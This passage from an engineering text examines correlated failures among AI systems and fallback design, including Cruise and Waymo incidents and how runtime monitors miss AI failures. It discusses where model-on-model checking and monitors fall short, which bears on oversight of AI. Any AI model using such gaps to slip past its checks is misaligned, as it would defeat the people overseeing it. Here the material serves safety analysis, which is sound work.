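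Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If they had failed independently at those rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

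Sharing a university did not explain this, because the common faults appeared in programs from both universities. The programmers had made the same mistakes in the same difficult places. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases.

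A model by the researchers Eckhardt and Lee shows why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. The chance that two versions both fail on that input is θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence leaves out the variance term, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail elsewhere. A version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. At the water plant, the first heavy rain after a long drought might be a hard input for every controller.

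Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating it. Other defenders had better answers. Littlewood and Miller argued for making the teams use different methods, so that inputs hard for one team might be easy for another. In their model, joint failures can even be rarer than independence predicts. Hatton argued that voting can be worthwhile even when failures are correlated. Knight and Leveson partly agreed, writing that their result ruled out the reliability figures that assumed independence but not the method itself.

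*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by giving the old specification to AI coding agents, and its results support both sides. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting versions passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

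Majority voting among three versions still cut the average from 387 failures to 131. This drop slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because a single version with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and two good versions can outvote one bad one. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, since voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

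Developers train language models on much of the same text, which is a reason to expect the models to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

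Asking the same model twice helps little. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that interpret images on following paths and reporting a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed, they gave an identical wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Different image models also have similar weaknesses. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), when two leading models both answered a question wrongly, they made the same type of error 71% to 76% of the time.

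Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

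k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.39). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

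That explanation is less likely for program code, which either passes its tests or doesn't. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When the solutions came from a single model, the figure was below 30%.

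Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right.

### When one model checks another

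A utility might ask a second language model to check the first one's instructions to staff, and treat agreement as a sign of safety. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied a simple version of this, in which pairs of models judged the same claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Kim and colleagues found that models used as examiners gave weaker models too much credit, because the examiners accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

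Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading that activity it rose slightly. Their formula explains why the benefit was so small:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

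Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation. The first term measures the overlap due to chance, which was a good part of the total because these models made so many mistakes.

For rare failures, the second term dominates. If each checker is wrong 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 gives 11 joint failures in 10,000, the same as a β of 10%. A correlation of 0.36 gives 37, and 0.26 gives 27. A different model family could therefore be worth more in a safety system than in this experiment, but the utility would still have far more than the 1 joint failure in 10,000 expected from independent checkers. These figures are only a guide, since nobody knows whether correlations measured on frequent mistakes also hold for rare ones.

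### Many operators, few suppliers

Shared mistakes matter more when many organisations buy the same model. Shelby notes that a small number of firms supply the most capable models, and that the computing infrastructure behind them is even more concentrated. A single customer can't see how many others depend on the same supplier, and can't fix the problem alone. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said this concentration could put the whole financial system at risk. British law lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten financial stability, which brings them under the regulators' rules.

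Relying on one shared model can leave the average risk unchanged and still make the worst case much worse. Suppose twenty towns each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of a serious dosing failure. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year, whether or not the towns share a model. If the failures are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 1.7%, and the chance of all twenty is practically zero. If every failure comes from a fault in one shared model, the chance that all twenty towns fail together is 1% a year. A connection to the next town is then useless as a backup, because that town's water is unsafe too.

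Buying the AI and its backup from different companies reduces the risk that both fail together but may not remove it. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. They also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible method would reject, but using different models did not give them 20 independent chances.

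### How much independence each remedy buys

The main remedies remove different shared causes:

| Remedy | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Some learned mistakes | Hard inputs, overlapping training data, the same sensors |
| Another supplier | One company's outage, bad update or withdrawal | Similar learned mistakes; perhaps the same data centre or underlying model |
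| Another sensor of the same kind | A broken part | Mud, vibration, a manufacturing defect |
| Another physical principle | Conditions that mislead one kind of sensor | Shared software, power and wiring |
| A non-digital device | Software faults, updates and intruders | Floods, poor maintenance, a forgotten bypass |

Another model can help considerably if its design is different enough. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested software that detects objects in a driving simulator. One model got 19% of detections wrong. With five different models, all five were wrong on only 4%. When they gave one model images from five cameras, the figure was 10%, about the same as with two different models and one camera. These are the lowest error rates any method of combining the answers could achieve, and a real vote would do worse. The cameras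 were also only 30 centimetres apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about sensors that work in different ways.

Sensors of the same kind can all fail from a single physical cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Sensors that work on different physical principles help; low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines its sensors' readings, in which case different sensors may not be enough.

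The water utility could put a mechanical scale under its chlorine tank. If the AI opened the valve fully, the tank would empty twenty times faster than normal, and the scale would show this even if the chlorine analyser had failed. The scale could not detect a dose that was too low for the condition of the river. Operators could check for that by hand with a chemical that changes colour, without relying on the analyser or the plant's computers.

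Grosvenor and colleagues report that the main common-cause concern in nuclear control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy. They also warn against using a model's own confidence as a check, since it shares the model's blind spots. For an overdose, the non-digital options are clearly the best, because the mechanical switch and the small dosing pump run no software and so can't share a software fault with the AI. The utility should still keep the bypass keys for the two layers separate and have a second person confirm that both layers are back in service.

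Human judgement can be a more independent check than another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three suppliers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. This advantage disappears if the people see the AI's answer first and simply accept it.

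### Measuring dependence before an accident

Testing each layer separately cannot measure β, because two layers that each fail 1% of the time have the same individual records whether they always fail together or never do. The utility has to test them together, with the same inputs and under the same conditions, and count how often both fail.

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 joint tests without a double failure would show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in 1,000 demands. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests, which is practical for software but would wear out a valve.

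Checking the layers in pairs isn't enough if there are three or more. Suppose three checks each fail half the time, and every pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. All three might still fail together a quarter of the time, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 suppliers all failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% calculated from their pairwise correlations. The size of that gap is uncertain, because 5.2% is only 17 problems and a wrong answer key would look the same as a unanimous mistake. It is better to count the cases that every model gets wrong, as Chen recommends. No vote among the models can get those cases right.

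Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors. The count misses cases where both models consistently believe the same falsehood, so a low count is not evidence of safety.

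Staff need to trace each layer's power, wiring, location, software updates and maintenance crew, and look for anything that two or more layers share, because random tests won't reveal that two devices share a fuse. While the valve is isolated from the town, they can then cause the shared failure on purpose, for example by cutting power to one room or freezing one data feed, and see which layers stop working.

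The utility can also estimate β from its maintenance records. Whenever staff find one layer broken, they should immediately check the other and record the result. If the same cause had disabled both layers on 2 of 20 occasions, β would be about 10%. If this had not happened on any of the 20, the 3/n rule would show only that β was below about 15%.

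## Whether there is a safe state to fall back to

A backup that survives the AI's failure still needs a safe state to put the system into. The chlorine trip has one, because closing a valve stops an overdose. An airliner at 35,000 feet has no equivalent, because the crew must keep flying it until it lands.

Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if a failure takes it to a safe state, as when a broken wire turns a railway signal red. A *fail-operational* design keeps working after a failure, usually because another unit takes over. A system in a *degraded mode* keeps running but does less. For example, an airliner with one failed engine flies lower and lands early, and a grid operator who is short of power disconnects some districts to keep the rest supplied.

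A system that has to keep running after a fault needs more equipment than one that can safely stop. If two computers on a train disagree, the train can brake without anyone knowing which is right. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep following one of its computers, so designers usually add a third to outvote the faulty one.

A fallback also has to last until the system reaches a state that really is safe. Suppose a backup fails on average once in 1,000 hours:

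| Situation | Time the backup must work | Chance that it fails in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A car pulls over | 10 seconds | 1 in 360,000 |
| An airliner diverts across an ocean | 3 hours | 1 in 333 |
| A patient stays on a backup ventilator | 2 weeks | 29% |

The last row shows why hospitals keep hand-squeezed breathing bags and spare ventilators nearby. If a spare arrives within ten minutes, the chance of failure drops to 1 in 6,000.

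Some safe states are temporary. The water plant can stay closed only until its storage tank runs dry. A nuclear reactor still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown, so it needs cooling even when stopped.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the safe state of an automated car its *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. A Level 3 car, such as BMW's, can alert the driver to take over first. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, has to reach the condition by itself, whether by stopping in its lane, pulling over or returning to a depot.

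The term is weaker than "safe state" because the lowest risk available may still be high, as it is for a car that stops on a motorway with no hard shoulder. The definition also refers only to crashes, so a robotaxi that stopped across the entrance to a fire station could satisfy it.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

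Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Exponent found that the robotaxi had tracked both the woman and the other car correctly before the impact, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After the impact, the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the robotaxi had hit her and where the robotaxi itself was, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains.

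Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane risks another collision. The fallback was wrong because it relied on the same mistaken assessment of the crash as the rest of the software. It had the common-cause weakness described in the previous section, even though nothing in the steering or brakes had failed.

The software should have moved the car only if it was very likely that nobody was underneath, for the same reason that an operator should switch off a dosing model on slight suspicion. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as waiting in the lane, that probability needed to be at least 99.9%. The software had just lost track of a pedestrian, so it had no good basis for an estimate that high.

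Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to an investigation record from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the recall affected 950 vehicles that might pull over after a collision when they should stay still. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state said in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the next morning, as Cruise acknowledged in its account.

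A better fallback would not depend on the software's classification. The car could carry a separate sensor underneath, or stay stopped after any contact until a remote worker had looked at the camera images. The second option works only if a worker responds quickly.

### 1,593 stops in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests eventually came in faster than staff could answer them.

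SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco transport authority's summary of a city hearing, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure appears to count stops rather than cars. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car.

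More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, which fits the city's figure of at least 63 retrievals. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include ordinary delays, such as waiting behind other traffic, so dark signals did not cause all of them. Its filing does not give the number they did cause, and at the March hearing its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

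The harm to other people is better documented. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

A small shortage of remote staff can stop many cars. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and each car drives for 12 minutes between requests. They can then support 40 × 12 = 480 cars with hardly any waiting. Each car beyond that adds about one to the number standing still. With 600 cars, the queue grows until 120 are standing still at any moment, each for three minutes. With 800 cars, 320 are standing still, each for eight minutes.

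Waiting for confirmation is a cautious choice for one car at a dark traffic signal, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at the same time. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

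A fallback that is safe for one machine can be unsafe when many use it at once. German rules once required rooftop solar equipment to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. This protected the grid when solar panels were rare. Once Germany had many gigawatts of them, a simultaneous disconnection could have caused a blackout, so the government made owners change the settings. The water utility's fallback has a similar flaw. Its fixed dose uses 75% more chlorine than usual. One plant can order an early delivery, but if a bad update switched all twenty of the supplier's plants to a similar dose, they would all need extra chlorine at once.

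Waymo's cars handled the dark traffic signals without notable trouble for the first few hours of the San Francisco power outage. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help began to rise well above the usual volume, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. A Waymo manager told a hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

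These changes address the cause of the December jam, but they partly depend on the cars receiving a message. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. A convincing test would cut the cars off from the network and turn off the traffic lights at the same time.

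California has not gone that far. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 to describe its procedures for major disruptions, and approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. The commission replied in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe operation on public roads is a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

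California's new DMV rules let emergency officials declare a zone that robotaxis must leave and may not enter (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies have two minutes to direct their fleets out and must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The rules are an improvement because they treat the fleet as one system, but a car that is stuck in a jam or out of contact cannot comply.

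### Barred from the freeway

On a freeway, a stopped car is itself a hazard, so a robotaxi has fewer good fallbacks there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes.

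Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the second reason applies, avoiding one danger led the car into another, much as pulling over did for Cruise's car.

Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one, but it did not solve the problem. New recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

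Three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because crews work in construction zones.

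Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

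The ban puts the whole fleet into a degraded mode, limited to city streets. Waymo had already used the same remedy for floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Better sensors alone would not have helped, because the car had correctly detected the danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood.

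The great advantage of keeping cars off a road is that they don't have to recognise a cone or a puddle. Waymo can do this only because its fleet has somewhere else to drive and the company can do without the freeway trips for a while. The restriction also doesn't protect against dangers that nobody has yet connected with a type of road or weather. These events don't negate Waymo's record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but nobody could have predicted the closed-lane events from that record.

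### Keeping an emergency plan available

Most of these fallbacks began only after a car was in trouble. *Contingency-aware motion planning* begins earlier, with software that chooses each action so that the car can still either complete its normal plan or carry out an emergency plan.

A survey by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, compares this with switching after a fault or hazard appears. The survey calls switching *reactive*. The Simplex switch is an example. A *proactive* planner prepares for several possible futures before it can tell which one will happen. It works roughly like this:

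1. List a few possible futures, such as "a pedestrian steps out" and "nobody does".
2. Plan a path for each one, and require every path to avoid a collision.
3. Make the paths identical until the moment when the car can tell which future it is in.
4. Require each path to end in a state from which a reactive safeguard could keep the car safe indefinitely.
5. Carry out the first command, then plan again with the latest sensor readings.

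The third step is essential. A car cannot brake for a pedestrian in one future and speed up in the other before it has seen whether the pedestrian exists. If u is the command at step k, and the car can first tell futures A and B apart at step τ, the condition is

u(k, A) = u(k, B) for every k before τ

**A hidden crossing.** Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a pedestrian crossing. A parked van hides anyone about to step out until the car is 12 metres away. The car takes half a second to react and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At speed v, the distance it needs to stop is

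0.5v + v²/(2 × 8)

At 13.9 metres per second this is 19 metres, which is 7 too many. A purely reactive car that kept its speed would hit the pedestrian at about 38 kilometres per hour, even with a perfect sensor and perfect brakes. To stop within 12 metres, it must be going no faster than

0.5v + v²/16 = 12, so v ≈ 10.4 metres per second

or about 37.5 kilometres per hour. The proactive planner therefore slows to that speed before the crossing comes into view. If somebody is there, the car stops. If not, it speeds up again.

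The table compares this with a car that always stops at such crossings. It assumes both cars normally slow down and speed up at a gentle 2 metres per second squared.

| Approach | If a pedestrian steps out | Time lost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving at 50 km/h and react | Collision at about 38 km/h | None |
| Slow to 37.5 km/h and keep both plans open | Car stops in time | 0.4 seconds |
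| Always stop | Car stops in time | 6.9 seconds |

Keeping both plans open delays the car only slightly here, but the delay grows in worse conditions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it must slow to 29 kilometres per hour and loses about 1.2 seconds. A passenger might not notice that at one crossing, but fifty such crossings would add a minute to a route.

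Zheng and colleagues call the states from which no action can prevent a failure the *inevitable failure set*. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, 12 metres from the crossing, is in this set if a pedestrian steps out but is safe if nobody does. By then it is too late to switch to a backup. A reactive safeguard could avoid this by treating every hidden crossing as occupied when it calculates its limits, but that calculation is itself a form of planning ahead. The survey therefore treats the two methods as complementary.

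It also finds that engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the car and increasingly use proactive ones for the behaviour of other road users. One reason may be that preparing for internal faults in advance can require much larger safety margins. Suppose one car follows another at 30 metres per second, and the front car brakes as hard as it can. With the same reaction time and dry-road braking as before, the rear car needs a gap of 15 metres. It would need 71 metres to be ready to lose half its braking power at the same moment. Few operators would accept such a gap all day to guard against two rare events happening at once.

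The planner can prepare only for futures that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues define a contingency as a "known unknown", an event whose form engineers know but whose timing they don't. The list also has to be short, because a single yes-or-no condition that could change at any of 20 steps gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. According to the survey, engineers can often give formal guarantees for physical hazards, but they still rely heavily on tests for situations that are unfamiliar or that depend on what something means. A line of patrol cars deliberately slowing traffic is probably one of these situations.

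Still, the method would have produced a better response in San Francisco in 2023 if its designers had listed "someone may be under the car" as a possible future after any collision. Pulling over was acceptable only if nobody was there, but staying stopped was acceptable either way, so the car would have waited until it could tell whether someone was underneath.

A fleet operator can apply the same rule to its cars as a group. In the invented example, the remote staff could support 480 cars during a blackout, so an operator with 800 cars in the area should park 320 of them when the signals start to fail, while its staff can still answer and the streets are clear. If the power returns ten minutes later, the operator will have lost some fares and annoyed some passengers. If it waits for the queue to form, many of the cars it wants to park will already be stuck at intersections.

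## Whether failures are noticed and people can take over in time

Parking a fleet before the queue forms works only if somebody notices the trouble early enough. The same condition applies to any response that begins after the failure does:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The *time to harm* is the time between a dangerous output and the first harm it causes. To prevent that harm, people must notice the failure and take over within this time. If a pump is too small to deliver an overdose, no one has to intervene in time to prevent one.

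Suppose the water utility still has its large chlorine valve, both protection layers have failed, and the AI orders a huge overdose. The first customer lives 2 kilometres down the main, and the water moves at 0.7 metres per second (invented figures, as before). It arrives after

2,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2,860 seconds, or about 48 minutes

If staff test the water once an hour, an overdose that begins just after one test can reach the customer 48 minutes later, which is 12 minutes before the next test. If staff need 10 minutes to decide what to do and 5 to act, they can protect the customer only if a test comes within 33 minutes of the start of the overdose. With hourly tests, that happens only about 55% of the time.

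A separate analyser that reports every five minutes brings the total to 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 minutes and leaves a margin of 28 minutes. The last five minutes must be enough to close a valve on the main, because closing only the chlorine valve would leave overdosed water flowing to the customer. On a hot evening, when the town draws water twice as fast, the time to harm falls to 24 minutes and the margin to 4 minutes, so the utility should plan for the fastest flow it expects.

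### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had about 45 minutes to stop a failure in its ordinary trading software on 1 August 2012, but lost more than $460 million. According to the US stock-market regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a setting that Knight had reused for the new code switched on an old function, which no longer detected when it had filled an order. While processing 212 customer orders, the software sent millions of orders to the market in that time.

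Starting at 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error. These e-mails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

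Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they used a standard remedy for a bad update and returned to the previous version. Removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly switched on the old function there too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but even an automatic cut-off at $200 million would have acted within about a minute and a half.

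### Ways to detect a failure

Knight's software could have compared the orders going out with those coming in. Engineers have several such methods for AI, and each misses something:

| Detector | At the water plant | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Alarm if the dose leaves the range from 1.5 to 4 milligrams per litre | An ordinary dose that is too low for a changed river |
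| Cross-check with physics or another sensor | Compare the chlorine at the outlet with the level that chemistry predicts | An error in a reading that both sides of the comparison use |
| Confidence estimate | The model gives a range with each dose, and a wide range raises the alarm | A wrong dose with a narrow range |
| Test for unfamiliar inputs | Compare today's readings with the training records | Too many by-products after an ordinary storm |

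The last method is attractive for unlisted failures because it needs no description of what might go wrong. A simple version measures how far each reading is from its average in the training data. A better one also considers how the readings normally move together. If a and b are two readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and r is the correlation between them, their *Mahalanobis distance* D from the training data is given by

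D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose cloudiness and organic content usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is only about 1.5. If cloudiness is 1.5 above and organic content is 1.5 below, D is about 6.7, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The mismatch might mean that the organic content sensor has frozen or that clay has washed into the river.

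A model can, however, handle some unfamiliar inputs well and still fail on familiar ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitors that test for unfamiliar data from monitors that try to predict when a particular model will fail. Citing earlier work, it describes the first kind as at best a rough proxy for actual mistakes. It also notes that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong, which makes their confidence estimates less reliable.

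### How often detectors miss

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured the difference on software that finds people in pictures. A monitor rejects any picture in which the software seems likely to miss someone. They set each monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate, then counted how many people the software found in the pictures the monitor accepted.

In ordinary photographs, the software alone found 64.3% of the people. Three standard tests for unfamiliar inputs raised that only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, while the team's own monitor raised it to 84.5%. The monitor had learned from examples in which the software missed people, and it compares the software's internal signals with those of a separate, general-purpose image model.

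The team then used the same setting on six kinds of unfamiliar pictures. On average, the software found only 34.2% of the people in pictures that the new monitor accepted. Sketches, cartoons and tattoos account for much of this, but they matter less to most safety systems than rain, snow and fog. In those weather conditions, the software found 71.4% of the people, still missing more than a quarter, compared with 67.3% to 68.3% for the three standard tests.

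Results for robots are similar. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports five tests for unfamiliar inputs on a robot-control model that succeeded in 40.3% of its attempts. The tests are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. They scored between 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.70 could mean catching 70% of failures while raising a false alarm on 30% of successes.

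Monitors work better when engineers can specify what a correct output looks like. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor of this type caught 29 of 31 silent failures in a perception system. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 99%. The false-alarm rate was at most 3.6%, with 95% confidence. The engineers had tuned the monitor on normal and difficult cases, so the results are better evidence about failures they could anticipate than about completely unexpected ones.

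For the water utility, the most dependable detector is therefore one that measures the hazard itself. A low-chlorine alarm at the outlet would eventually catch the effect of new farmland, a bad update or a frozen sensor. A test for unfamiliar inputs might warn of the farmland earlier, since the river's organic content had risen above anything in the training records, but it should only supplement the alarm.

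### Why operators learn to ignore alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the dosing model goes dangerously wrong on one day in 1,000. A detector catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days. In 1,000 days, it should produce 0.95 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 1.9%

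Alarms at the plant come about every 20 days, and there is an even chance that the first 36, about two years' worth, are all false. An operator who has seen only false alarms for that long may have stopped checking carefully.

A higher detection rate would not solve this problem, but fewer false alarms would:

| Failures caught | Normal days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
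| 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49% |

False alarms also do harm. CISA warns that alarm errors from AI can distract operators, add to their mental load and lead to further mistakes. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly write that AI that advises operators can overwhelm them with alerts when time is short.

An alarm that is wrong 98% of the time can still be worth acting on. If switching to the fixed dose costs $2,000 and a dangerous dose costs $1 million, as assumed earlier, switching is worthwhile whenever the probability of a dangerous dose is above 0.2%. Responding to all 51 alarms would cost about $102,000 and prevent an expected $950,000 of harm. The utility could therefore let the detector make the switch automatically, instead of relying on a tired operator who may take later alarms less seriously.

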